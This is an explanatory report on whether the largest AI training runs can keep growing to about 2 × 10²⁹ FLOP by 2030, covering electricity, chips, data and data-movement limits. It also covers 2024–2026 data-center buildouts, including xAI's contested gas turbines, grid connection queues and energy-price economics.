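If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, which used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible, because it fell within or below the estimated range for each limit. It expected electricity to run short first and chips second.

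### The power for one run

The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. Six years of growth would make the largest training run about 5,000 times bigger. With the same chips and methods, it would need 135 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the average output of all American power stations in 2023. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this figure. Chips were doing 28% more operations per watt each year, which would cut the power needed by a factor of about 4 by 2030. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would halve it again. Runs were also getting 20% longer each year, so by 2030 a developer could spread the work over 3 times as many days.

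27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

A large aluminum smelter, one of the hungriest industrial sites there is, draws about 1 gigawatt.

The factor of 3 for longer runs is the least certain part of the estimate. Llama's run took 72 days, so the 2030 run would last about seven months. That is below Epoch AI's estimate of the useful maximum, 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). But companies may prefer much shorter runs, like the recent ones of about two months. If runs don't get longer, the estimate rises from 5.6 to 17 gigawatts.

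The factor of 4 for better chips, on the other hand, may be too low. In 2025, Epoch AI revised the forecast in a white paper written with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). They found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had improved by 40% a year, compared with 26% for a broader set of chips. Six years at 40% gives a factor of 7.5. With that factor, and if training runs don't get longer, the estimate is about 9 gigawatts.

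The white paper forecast that the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. It assumed that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year while runs lengthened by only 10% to 20% a year, so power demand would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Over five years, the difference between those two rates of power growth compounds to a factor of four, which is the full width of the forecast. The forecast covers only demand, and Epoch AI warned that suppliers might not deliver that much power by 2030, especially at the upper end.

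If training runs are shorter, developers could accept slower growth instead of using more power. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer between August 2025 and September 2029. Fivefold growth in compute would then drop to about 3.6-fold if developers did not make up the difference with more chips.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extended historical trends to project about 10²⁹ FLOP and 10 gigawatts for the largest run. This is half the compute of the 2024 projection and nearly twice the power. The estimates therefore agree on a power demand of several gigawatts but on little else.

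### How much power one developer could get

To estimate how much power a single site could get, Epoch AI mainly looked at existing power stations and data centers. Only about 27 American power stations had a capacity above 2.5 gigawatts, and they had sold much of their output under long contracts. Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center cluster, had nearly 300 data centers with a combined capacity of 5 gigawatts, and local utilities' plans implied about 10 gigawatts by 2030. One campus was unlikely to get as much power as that whole region. Companies were already discussing campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, and several have since started building them.

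A developer could get more power by training one model at several sites. To estimate how much more, Epoch AI started with about 40 gigawatts of American data center capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, this would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary data centers, which handle websites, storage and business software, would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the largest company would have a third of that and could use 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, for one training run.

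This estimate is the difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to changes in either. If total capacity grew 20% a year instead of 15%, it would reach about 119 gigawatts and leave 59 for AI, twice as much. This helps explain why the final range, 2 to 45 gigawatts, is so wide. So far the central growth rate has held up. It implies 53 gigawatts in 2026, and Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi put American capacity that year at 56, although they may not count it the same way. The white paper with EPRI projected a larger share for AI and described more than 50 gigawatts in the United States by 2030 as plausible.

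Training can be split across several sites because each site can process part of a batch separately, and the sites need to combine their results only once per batch, before updating the model's parameters. Epoch AI imagined an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber connecting the main American data center regions. Light takes 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and each update needs two trips. That allows about 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP if each batch contains 60 million tokens.

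The volume of data is more of a problem than the distance. One of the fastest network switches of 2024 would need about five seconds to exchange the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can lay more fiber and install more switches, and both cost little compared with the chips. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, though it did not say how far apart they were.

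Epoch AI also estimated that by 2030 the electricity supply for a cluster would cost about 40% as much as the chips, even if the power came from new gas plants that capture their carbon emissions. A company that could afford the chips could therefore probably afford the power. But a new transmission line takes about ten years, so the ranges in the table assume no building beyond what utilities and analysts already expected.

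### Chips

Epoch AI based its chip estimate on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which were already limiting production. Manufacturers' plans suggested that output would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The supply of processors looked ample by comparison, since the two million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production lines.

Epoch AI then estimated total chip production through 2030, assuming each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last. In the median case, one developer could use about 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Continuing the trend in training compute would require fewer than 20 million, running for six months. If TSMC used all its advanced production lines for AI chips from 2024 on, the largest possible run would be only about ten times bigger.

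Sales since then suggest that the median was, if anything, cautious. Epoch AI assumed that a single run would use 26% of the world's stock, so a run on 100 million H100-equivalents implies a stock of about 385 million. Companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows the capacity sold each quarter growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the stock grows at that rate too, it will reach 385 million early in 2029. Memory and packaging were short again in 2026, which makes that growth less certain than it was.

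### Data

By the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the searchable web contained around 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, with a range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion depending on what is counted. Training on all 500 trillion would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so text alone would fall short of the 2030 projection.

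Pictures and video could fill the gap, but nobody knows how much text they are worth. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI's central guess was that each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens, which would add more than 400 trillion tokens. But it considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens plausible, and it was unclear whether training on video would make a model better at programming or mathematics. The estimate for data therefore had the widest range of the four limits.

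The calculation also assumes the model size that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Companies that train smaller models for longer use up text sooner. Mixture-of-experts models might also use it up sooner, by a factor of ten or more, although researchers know less about how much data these models need.

Developers can get around the shortage by using models to produce training data. The 2024 study left this synthetic data out of its ranges because the evidence was mixed, which was more cautious than necessary. Models trained on their own output can get worse, and filtering out bad answers requires a program that can recognize them. But checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, particularly in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI calculated that a model trained with ten times as much compute as its predecessor could learn entirely from the predecessor's worked-out answers, and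 that producing these answers would take about as much compute as the training itself.

Reasoning models soon made synthetic data routine. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason from problems with checkable answers. The problems totaled tens of millions of tokens, and R1 generated trillions of tokens of attempts at them. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day for all purposes. At that rate, a year's output would be more than twice the size of Llama 3.1's training set. *AI in 2030* projects that developers could run out of public text before 2030, perhaps before 2027, and still keep scaling. They would need more compute to generate synthetic data, so the shortage of data would partly become a shortage of chips.

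### Moving data during training

However many chips a developer has, some steps in training must happen one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out how long those steps take. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. On an Nvidia A100 chip, even a very small multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds, and passing the result to other chips takes about as long again. With four such multiplications per layer for each batch, two on the way forward and two on the way back, the minimum length of a run is

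4 × 9 microseconds × number of layers × number of batches

A model with 100 layers therefore needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per batch and can process at most about 2.2 billion batches in three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, the total is 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained on that many tokens should have about 430 trillion parameters, and the run would use about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's full simulation gave a ceiling of about 10³¹ FLOP, which adding chips cannot raise.

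Larger batches can raise the ceiling on training compute. Doubling the batch size doubles the tokens a run can process, which justifies a model twice as large, so the ceiling rises fourfold. Epoch AI's August study assumed batches of 60 million tokens, a figure people had attributed to GPT-4, and allowed training to last up to nine months. It also accounted for slower communication between servers, and estimated a ceiling of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. Nobody knows how large batches can get before the extra text stops helping, so the ceiling could be off by a factor of ten or more.

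Training becomes less efficient well before it reaches an absolute limit. As developers divide a model among more chips, each chip does less arithmetic for every number it fetches, and eventually it has to wait for data. For a three-month run on H100s with ordinary connections, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that efficiency starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP. A later summary by Epoch AI gives 2 × 10²⁸. The 2030 projection is ten to twenty times larger than these figures, yet the August study mentioned the problem only in a note, which said that waiting for data would probably matter sooner than the delays it had modeled.

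The projection can still hold despite this. The threshold rises with the square of a run's length, so extending a run from three months to nine raises it ninefold. Faster connections that Nvidia already sold in 2024 would raise it to about 10³⁰. More chips still help past the threshold. In a typical case, eight times as many chips would each work half as efficiently and together do four times as much work. But the developer would have to buy and power all of them, so the limits on chips and electricity are tighter than they look when considered separately.

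### The energy in one operation

The power calculation assumes that chips keep getting more efficient. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how long this can continue. Practically all of today's processors use CMOS circuits, which store a bit as electric charge and turn the stored energy into heat whenever the bit changes.

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor that used so little energy would make constant errors, so a reliable one needs roughly ten to a few hundred times as much. A single 4-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors, and perhaps as many as 3,000. In modern chips, the wires between transistors use more energy than the transistors do. Sending one bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules, at least six times as much as a complete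 16-bit operation.

Ho and colleagues combined ranges for all these quantities and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, which gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so chips could become about 207 times more efficient. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction.

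At the two rates of improvement that Epoch AI measured, 40% and 26% a year, a 207-fold gain would take 16 or 23 years. Counting from 2023, chips would reach the limit between about 2039 and 2046. If the possible gain is only a fifth as large, they would reach it between 2034 and 2039. Either way, physical limits seem unlikely to prevent the four- to sevenfold gain in the power calculation for 2030, though engineers could get stuck earlier for other reasons.

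After that, electricity would set a minimum price for compute. In 2023, powering an H100 for five years cost about $3,000, a tenth of the price of the chip. Even if chips became almost free, a dollar's worth of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would power at most about 10²² 16-bit operations. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need only about $20 million of electricity, but one of 10³² would need $10 billion, not counting cooling. The estimate does not apply to computers that work on different principles, such as circuits that recover most of their energy instead of losing it as heat, or chips that communicate with light.

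### Money and competing uses

Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for the run it described would cost around $200 billion, but it did not try to predict whether anyone would pay for the run. It noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do even a small part of their work would justify the expense. This gives investors a good reason to consider such a run, but how they would react if the next model disappointed them is uncertain. *AI in 2030* lists a change in investors' mood among the most likely reasons for growth to depart from its trend.

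The study allowed for rival developers and inference, but assumed their shares of capacity were fixed. It assumed one company would have a third of all capacity, based on an estimate of Google's share of AI chips in early 2024 that ranged from 20% to 50%. But Google rents many of its chips to other companies, so not all the chips it owns are available for a training run. By the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

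The 80% share for training assumed that serving last year's model takes as much compute as training it did, and that this year's training run uses four times as much. Training then gets four units of compute for every one that goes to inference. In practice, inference has taken more than a fifth of compute, and in May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

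If, for example, the largest developer had only 15% of capacity and used 40% of that for one run, the run would have 1.8 gigawatts instead of 8. That is slightly below the study's range and, by its arithmetic, would support a run of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a third of the projection. At fourfold yearly growth, runs would reach the projected size only about ten months later. Errors in the shares therefore affect the forecast far less than a lasting change in the growth rate would.

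### The newest known runs

At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs would go from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 to 2 × 10²⁶ a year later and about 1.3 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. Grok 4 was well ahead of that trend in mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It is still the largest run anyone has publicly estimated, so the largest known run is now below the trend. If there has been no larger run, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold in each of the next four years to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

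Colossus 2 may well have been big enough for a much larger training run than Grok 4's. *Trends in AI* gives it a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while the comparison with Horinger that Epoch AI published the same week implies about 1.2 million. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, a site of that size could do 7 to 9 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, at least 15 times as many as went into Grok 4. But its owner may have had better uses for the chips. Transformer reported in 2025 that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance than continuing to scale up training runs on text.

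Even the figure for Grok 4 is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million, but says it relied on xAI's public statements, which were often vague. If both the chip-hours and the total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP are right, the chips averaged 57% of their maximum 16-bit speed. Meta reached about 40% with Llama 3.1, so xAI either trained partly at lower precision, ran its cluster unusually well or used less compute than estimated.

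Less is known about the training compute of many other models. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates the figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated, sometimes from hardware or cost and sometimes from test scores. When Epoch AI looked for Chinese models above 10²⁵ FLOP, several developers had published too little for a direct estimate, so it inferred the compute of their language models from benchmark results. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a database, but estimates inferred from results cannot be used as evidence that more compute produces better results. Satellite images show roughly how much a data center could compute, but not whether its chips are training one large model or answering users' questions.

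## 2024 to 2026: gigawatt data centers and the supply of electricity

In the summer of 2024, Epoch AI predicted that electricity would run short before chips or data. Elon Musk's company xAI was already short of electricity at a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, where it was installing 100,000 H100s to make a cluster called Colossus. The chips and their cooling needed about 170 megawatts. The site's grid connection could supply only 8 megawatts, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*.

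xAI had Colossus running in 122 days anyway. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had told the company to expect 24 months. It doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips by February 2025, 276 days after breaking ground.

Most of the early power came from gas that xAI burned on the site. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes how xAI rented truck-mounted engines and 16-megawatt turbines that ordinary trucks could deliver. The local utility had to build a substation, at xAI's expense, before it could supply the first 150 megawatts. Fortune (2025) reported in January that this power was not yet available. It became available by May, so the generators saved xAI four to eight months of waiting for those 150 megawatts. They would have saved much more time in busier markets such as Virginia, where waits exceed five years according to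 *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data company Cleanview.

The county health department did not require air permits for temporary turbines, The Daily Memphian reported in *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). xAI eventually had 35 turbines on the site. In July 2025 the department gave it a permit for 15. In *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), the Southern Environmental Law Center called installing all 35 unlawful. xAI promised emissions controls that would make the plant "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country," according to the TV station WREG.

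### Across the state line

xAI put the computers for its next data center, Colossus 2, in Memphis and the turbines nearby in Southaven, Mississippi. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* attributes the choice to opposition in Memphis. In July 2025, Mississippi's regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months.

That August, a consultant for the company told the regulator that it planned to have 16 turbines. It had 27 by January 2026 and 57 by May, according to counts drawn from court filings in a letter to Musk from Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees energy (Pallone, 2026). By July it had 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts (Gaffney, 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). SpaceX had by then bought xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI.

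The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026 over gas turbines in Mississippi. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened AI innovation and national security, but the court refused on October 19. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines are not exempt from permits as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The lawsuit can proceed, but the court has not yet decided on penalties or pollution controls.

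Moving quickly was expensive. SpaceX agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines in April 2026 and had ordered another $925 million of turbines for delivery through 2029. The turbines could also pollute the air for people living nearby. The NAACP estimated that the first 27 could emit 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, and Pallone estimated that the larger fleet could emit about 5,000 tons. Actual emissions depend on how much the turbines run and how well any pollution controls work.

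Fines alone would give the company little reason to stop running the turbines. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as one violation a day, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, which is less than the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX for computing capacity at the two Colossus sites. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious, since Colossus 2 had no grid power as of May, and xAI told the court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

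### What a few months are worth

Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud business earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Opening a 400-megawatt data center six months early would therefore bring in about $2.2 billion. New turbines to power it until the grid connection arrives would cost $600 million to $800 million, and the owner can keep them afterward as backup.

The revenue a company loses while its data center waits for power is not all profit, but the company still bears most of the data center's costs during the wait. Chips it has already bought lose value every month they sit idle, because newer ones keep arriving. Electricity is a small cost by comparison. For a gigawatt running all year, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs $88 million, so a company that pays 10 cents more than the grid price gives up less than a tenth of its revenue.

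SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* puts the rent for large amounts of compute available soon at up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, about four times the rent at an ordinary price of $3 per chip-hour. That is a peak price during a shortage, so it would be a risky basis for building a 20-year power plant, but even very expensive temporary power costs little compared with that rent.

Competition adds the risk that a model trained on a late cluster will be unwanted by the time it is finished. A typical frontier model on OpenRouter lost half its market share in 12 weeks. And once one company has shown that it can skip the queue for a grid connection, rivals that keep waiting fall behind. In October 2025, OpenAI and Oracle placed the largest order yet for on-site gas generation, 2.3 gigawatts for a site in Texas. Meta's plant in Ohio combines five types of turbines and engines, apparently because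 Meta bought whatever equipment it could get in time.

### The record for one site

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table lists each record holder and its capacity in H100-equivalents.

| Date | Site | Owner | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
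| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
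| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,475,000 |

Colossus 1 held the record for more than nine months, but from June 2025 until Colossus 2 took the record, no holder kept it for four months. Most of these figures are estimates by Epoch AI, which expects its estimate of a record-holder's capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for such errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, with a central figure of 3.3.

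The record for electrical power has grown more slowly than the record for capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that it doubles every ten months, which is a factor of 2.3 a year, compared with 3.3 for capacity. The ratio between the two rates, 1.4, matches the 40% yearly improvement in the efficiency of leading chips. Better chips therefore explain about a third of the growth in capacity, and companies had to find more electricity for the rest.

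In June 2026, Epoch AI projected how big each major site would be later in the year. By late November, New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta had roughly the capacity it had projected for June. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had reached a million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI had moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Meta's Prometheus was supposed to reach a million in October, but Epoch AI's November estimate was 770,000, about the same as in May. QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa was due to open in mid-November with 990,000 and was not yet among the five largest.

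Other evidence points to delays. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* describes an analysis of satellite images that found signs of delay at 40% of construction sites. Oracle and SB Energy, two of the builders, said their projects were on schedule, while construction executives complained of too few electricians and pipe fitters. An outsider's estimate of an opening date can easily be three months off, so several late sites and a known shortage of workers are stronger evidence of delays than a single late site.

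Epoch AI also predicted in June that no site would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. That still looks right, because a large data center takes well over a year to build, and any site that could pass Colossus 2 next spring would already be visible from above. The next candidates are Google's Goodnight in Texas, with 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, and Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million a month later. Colossus 2 has grown past the 1.1 million that Epoch AI expected in July, and its current size is almost exactly on the seven-month trend. The largest site will therefore not fall behind the trend until next year, when keeping up would require nearly 4 million by October. SpaceX could still prove the forecast wrong. SemiAnalysis considers the company's plan for 10 gigawatts in 2027 realistic, though that much power would probably be spread over several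 sites.

### From a request to a working connection

To get electricity for a data center, a developer normally starts by asking the local utility for a connection. Engineers then study what the new load would do to the network. Supply and demand on a grid have to match almost exactly at every moment, so a site that suddenly starts or stops drawing a gigawatt can cause blackouts far away. If other projects join or leave the queue for connections in the meantime, the engineers may have to repeat the study.

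If the existing lines can't carry enough power, the utility has to build new ones, which can take about ten years when the route crosses many properties. The third step is a substation, where transformers lower the voltage from long-distance levels to one the data center can use. Large transformers are mostly made to order, and in 2025 buyers were waiting two to three years for them. The last step is generating the power. A new power station needs its own connection study, and for most types the time from request to operation has grown to five years.

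The queue is long partly because developers file more requests than they need. Suppose a request has a 20% chance of approval within two years. A developer that files five requests in different places has a 67% chance of getting at least one approved, so filing five is sensible. When every developer does this, engineers have five times as many studies to do and everyone waits longer. By mid-2024, customers had asked AEP Ohio for 35 gigawatts, and the applicants did not control the land for 68% of that. Pandey and colleagues estimate that American utilities have received requests for about a terawatt, twice the average output of all the country's power stations. In Texas, tens of gigawatts of requests were arriving each month in 2025, and the grid operator had approved just over one gigawatt in a year.

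Most of the big clusters that opened in 2024 and 2025 still ran on grid power, because their owners had secured it in 2022 and 2023. Companies that started later have had to look for other sources.

### Ways around the queue

| Source of power | Scale | When it can be ready | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented mobile turbines and engines | 1.8 gigawatts at Southaven | weeks after delivery | few left to rent, air permits |
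| New small turbines and engines | 3 to 60 megawatts each | 1 to 3 years | full factories |
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | about 1 gigawatt | several years for the turbine, then 2 to build | turbine orders |
| Restarted nuclear plants | about 2.2 gigawatts from three plants | 2026 to 2029, on schedules announced in 2025 | very few suitable plants |
| Solar with batteries | 100 megawatts of panels planned at Colossus 1 | about 2 years | land and batteries |
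| Flexible demand | up to 76 gigawatts in the United States | once the utility agrees | utility rules |
| Data centers in orbit | prototypes | 2027 or later | launch and cooling |

Small turbines burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant, which uses waste heat to drive a second turbine. Buyers accept this because a crew can install a small turbine in two to four weeks. Factory capacity limits supply, particularly of turbine blades, which need unusual nickel alloys and other scarce materials. One of these, yttrium, is subject to Chinese export controls. Hundreds of small engines also need a lot of maintenance. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2-gigawatt plant made up of 5-megawatt engines would need about 500 of them, including spares, and more than 2,000 services a year.

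The nuclear restarts get more attention than their size deserves. Owners have decided to reopen three American plants: Palisades, Duane Arnold and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Together, the three would produce about as much electricity as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will need for its computers alone. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts that site at 2,263 megawatts when it is complete in 2028.

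Solar panels produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a data center that uses a constant gigawatt would need roughly 4 gigawatts of panels, enough batteries for about 15 hours, and a reserve for cloudy weeks. The 100-megawatt solar project at Colossus 1 will average about 25 megawatts, a twentieth of the site's 500-megawatt supply. Solar can save a lot of gas at a site like this, but it does not yet replace the turbines.

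Flexible demand, in which data centers draw less power from the grid when it is strained, looks like the best value among the supply options. Grids are built to meet demand in the hottest and coldest hours of the year, so much of their capacity is idle most of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new load without new power stations if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, during the most strained hours. A one-gigawatt data center earning $11 billion a year would lose about $28 million this way, compared with the full $11 billion if it waited a year for a full connection. Its developer could avoid most of the smaller loss by running backup generators. However, utilities need to be certain that a data center will cut its demand during a crisis, and many have no contract for this kind of service.

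In orbit, solar panels can have nearly constant sunlight and need no grid connection. The startup Starcloud launched a single H100 chip in November 2025, Google planned two test satellites for early 2027, and SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites for computing. These plans are at far too early a stage to relieve the shortages of 2027. The satellites would need large radiators to shed heat in a vacuum, and broken chips would be hard to replace.

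### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of global electricity, and projected that this would more than double by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023. According to Gaffney, data centers already use 4% to 5% of US electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute expects their share to reach 9% to 17% by 2030.

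These totals cover all data centers. For AI alone, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts worldwide power capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Data centers draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so AI data centers with that capacity would use 160 to 210 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as all American data centers used in 2023. Epoch AI now tracks 99 large AI sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

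This is still a small share of the world's electricity, but it is hard to supply because companies want so much of it in a few places and within a year or two. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and the numbers partly support this. Companies can nearly always get more power if they pay enough, but they may get it a year late.

### When a higher energy price slows scaling

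Whether expensive energy makes a developer build less depends on how quickly a better model becomes more valuable. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, model a developer that chooses a capability x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that current methods can achieve. The compute it needs is x^(1+α), and energy use rises in proportion. The market value of the model is θ × x^λ. If energy costs c per unit and a model at the frontier needs k units, then

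profit = θ × x^λ − c × k × x^(1+α)

Gui and Dai estimate α at 1.467, so a model with half the frontier capability needs only 18% of the energy.

The paper calls scaling market-led when value rises with capability at least as fast as energy use does, which means that λ is at least 1 + α. Its figures for the United States are a λ of 3.46, a market worth $109 billion at the frontier, and 326 terawatt-hours of energy to reach it. At 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy costs $29 billion, which leaves a profit of $80 billion. A model with half the capability would leave less than $5 billion. If the price of energy doubles, profit at the frontier falls to $52 billion, but a less capable model would still earn less. The developer therefore builds the frontier model at any price up to 33.5 cents, nearly four times the original price, and builds nothing above that.

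Scaling is resource-led when λ is smaller than 1 + α. The last improvements then cost more than they bring in, unless energy is cheap or the market very large, and the developer stops at

x = (θλ / ((1+α)ck))^(1/(1+α−λ))

For Europe, Gui and Dai use a λ of 1.98, a market of $19 billion and 311 terawatt-hours. With these values, a 10% increase in the price of electricity lowers capability by 18% and energy use by 38%. The table applies their figures to a developer that pays one price for all its electricity.

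| Price per kilowatt-hour | American case | European case | European case with the American market size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 cents | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 13 cents | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 26 cents | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 39 cents | 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

In the last column, scaling continues despite high energy prices if the market is big enough, even when value rises slowly. The full model adds a government that decides how much renewable power to make available. In the American case, renewable contracts cover only 0.6% of demand, because the developer builds a frontier model with or without them. Adding renewable power can even increase gas use if it makes an otherwise unprofitable frontier model profitable.

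In Gui and Dai's model, two competing developers each have a smaller market and keep less of the value of an improvement, so both give more weight to energy costs. In a medium-sized market, at least one of them stays within its supply of renewable power. With the other American figures unchanged, this effect disappears once the market is worth more than about $170 billion, and both go to the frontier using gas power. American investment in AI reached $286 billion in 2025, so the market may well have passed that point. The contest model instead predicts that total spending rises as rivals join. The two models disagree because they treat the prize differently. Gui and Dai's developers each choose once and gain nothing from being first, which leaves out much of what drives a race.

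The estimates of λ are weak because each rests on only three yearly observations, and other estimation methods can move China and Europe from one group to the other. The American result holds up under those methods. The model also leaves out the cost of chips. A gigawatt-year of electricity at 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $770 million, compared with roughly $12 billion to rent the computers that use it. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total by about 6%, much less than a delay of a few months would cost, so real developers are probably even less sensitive to energy prices than the American case suggests.

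### Bills, neighbors and elections

A new data center can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and power plants, and its customers use 10 terawatt-hours a year, so they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds 5 terawatt-hours of demand. If serving it costs another $300 million a year, everyone's price falls to 8.7 cents. If serving it costs $800 million, the price rises to 12 cents. If the utility spends that $800 million and the data center never opens, the existing customers pay 18 cents, so speculative requests for power can raise household bills.

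In PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, the price of guaranteed generating capacity rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. The grid's independent monitor attributed much of the increase to data centers. In March 2026, AI companies signed a pledge at the White House that households would not pay for the companies' electricity. Companies can also generate power on site, which keeps their demand off the public grid, but Representative Frank Pallone argues that this harms the health of people living nearby.

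Neighbors also live with the turbines' noise. Gaffney interviewed Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven turbines, pays $500 a month on her mortgage, and does not think her family could afford to move. A $7 million sound wall has done little to reduce the noise, and Logsdon and two other residents sued in June. SpaceXAI has also postponed, possibly until March 2027, an $80 million water recycling plant that it promised Memphis in 2024. "We need to focus on finishing Colossus 2," Musk wrote in April. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams give up safety to gain speed; SpaceXAI put off a benefit to its neighbors for the same reason. The Greater Memphis Chamber sided with the company in the permit dispute and praised the county for balancing economic growth with care for the environment.

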